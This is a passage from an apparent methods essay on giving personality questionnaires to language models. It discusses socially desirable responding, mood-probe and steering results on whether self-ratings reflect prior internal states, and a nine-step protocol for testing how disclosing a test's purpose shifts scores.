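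Socially desirable responding alone can't easily explain this result. If every model exaggerated its good qualities by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the correlation would not change. Either the models exaggerate by very different amounts, or their self-descriptions have little to do with their behaviour. In the second case, a questionnaire that removed all the exaggeration would still not predict behaviour.

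The choice of judges also matters. On a scale for being responsive and engaging, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras considers this difference only suggestive because it rests on a single uncorrected test. The difference is still a good reason to include some human ratings when checking a questionnaire against behaviour.

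### Is there an undistorted answer to recover?

A flattering answer is a distortion only if it misreports a state that existed before the question. A person who says she is calm but is often anxious had that anxiety before anyone asked. For a model's answer to be a distortion in the same sense, a comparable state would have to appear in its internal activity before the question.

The mood experiment by Martorell and Bianchi suggests that ratings only weakly reflect the state that the probes measure. The rating question itself shifted the probe readings. Among the combinations of model and mood where readings and ratings had a clear positive relationship, the reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variation in the ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%. For three of the four moods, including happiness, the ratings rose on average over ten turns of conversation while the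 readings fell.

However, the ratings did depend on the model's activations. When the researchers pushed the activations toward or away from a mood, the model's rating of that mood moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 cases, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points on a scale from 0 to 9, depending on the mood. But the ratings were not specific, since a mood's rating was most strongly related to that mood's own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, were no more specific.

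These results may mean that a model mostly constructs its answer when the question arrives, from internal activity that the question has already altered. The experiment concerned passing moods, and its probes may measure the mood expressed in the text, so this explanation may not extend to personality scores. Still, it makes it harder to argue that a true score exists before any questionnaire. For a model answering as itself, it is more realistic to find out how the answers vary with the prompt and whether any version of them predicts something else.

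### A protocol for varying disclosure

A study with that aim could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose the standard of comparison.** If the model stands in for people, collect answers from people who read the same disclosures. If it answers as itself, name in advance a behaviour that the score should predict.
2. **Use two formats.** Present the same statements as ratings, including some reverse-coded ones, and as pairs matched for desirability. The scoring model for the pairs needs many varied respondents, so calibrate it first on personas with known targets.
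3. **Write at least ten wordings of the prompt, each in four forms.** One adds a neutral sentence, one discloses the purpose, one predicts high scores and one predicts low scores. A separate request to make a good impression shows how far the scores can move.
4. **Ask each item in a fresh context.** Run the whole questionnaire in one prompt as a separate condition. With 60 statements, ten wordings, four forms and 20 repetitions, single ratings take 48,000 calls and pairs take 24,000. If that is too many, cut repetitions before wordings.
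5. **Hold the rest constant.** Use one model version, one set of sampling settings and one way of extracting answers, and randomise the order of the options in every condition.
6. **Check recognition afterwards.** Ask what the test measures in a copy of the conversation, after the model has given its rating, so that this question cannot affect the score.
7. **Measure behaviour in new conversations** that contain no part of the questionnaire, and have people rate at least a sample of it.
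8. **Analyse the wordings, not the individual answers.** For each wording, subtract the neutral result from the disclosed one and keep the sign.
9. **Report the shift in scale points first.** Give its range across wordings, the number of refusals and the exact text of every prompt. If the report also uses *d*_z or human standard deviations, state which spread is in the denominator.

A report on the invented ratings of "I get stressed out easily" under ten wordings would read: "Disclosing the purpose lowered the rating by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with a neutral sentence of the same length. The difference ranged from −0.5 to +0.2 across ten wordings (sign-flip test, p = 0.035)."
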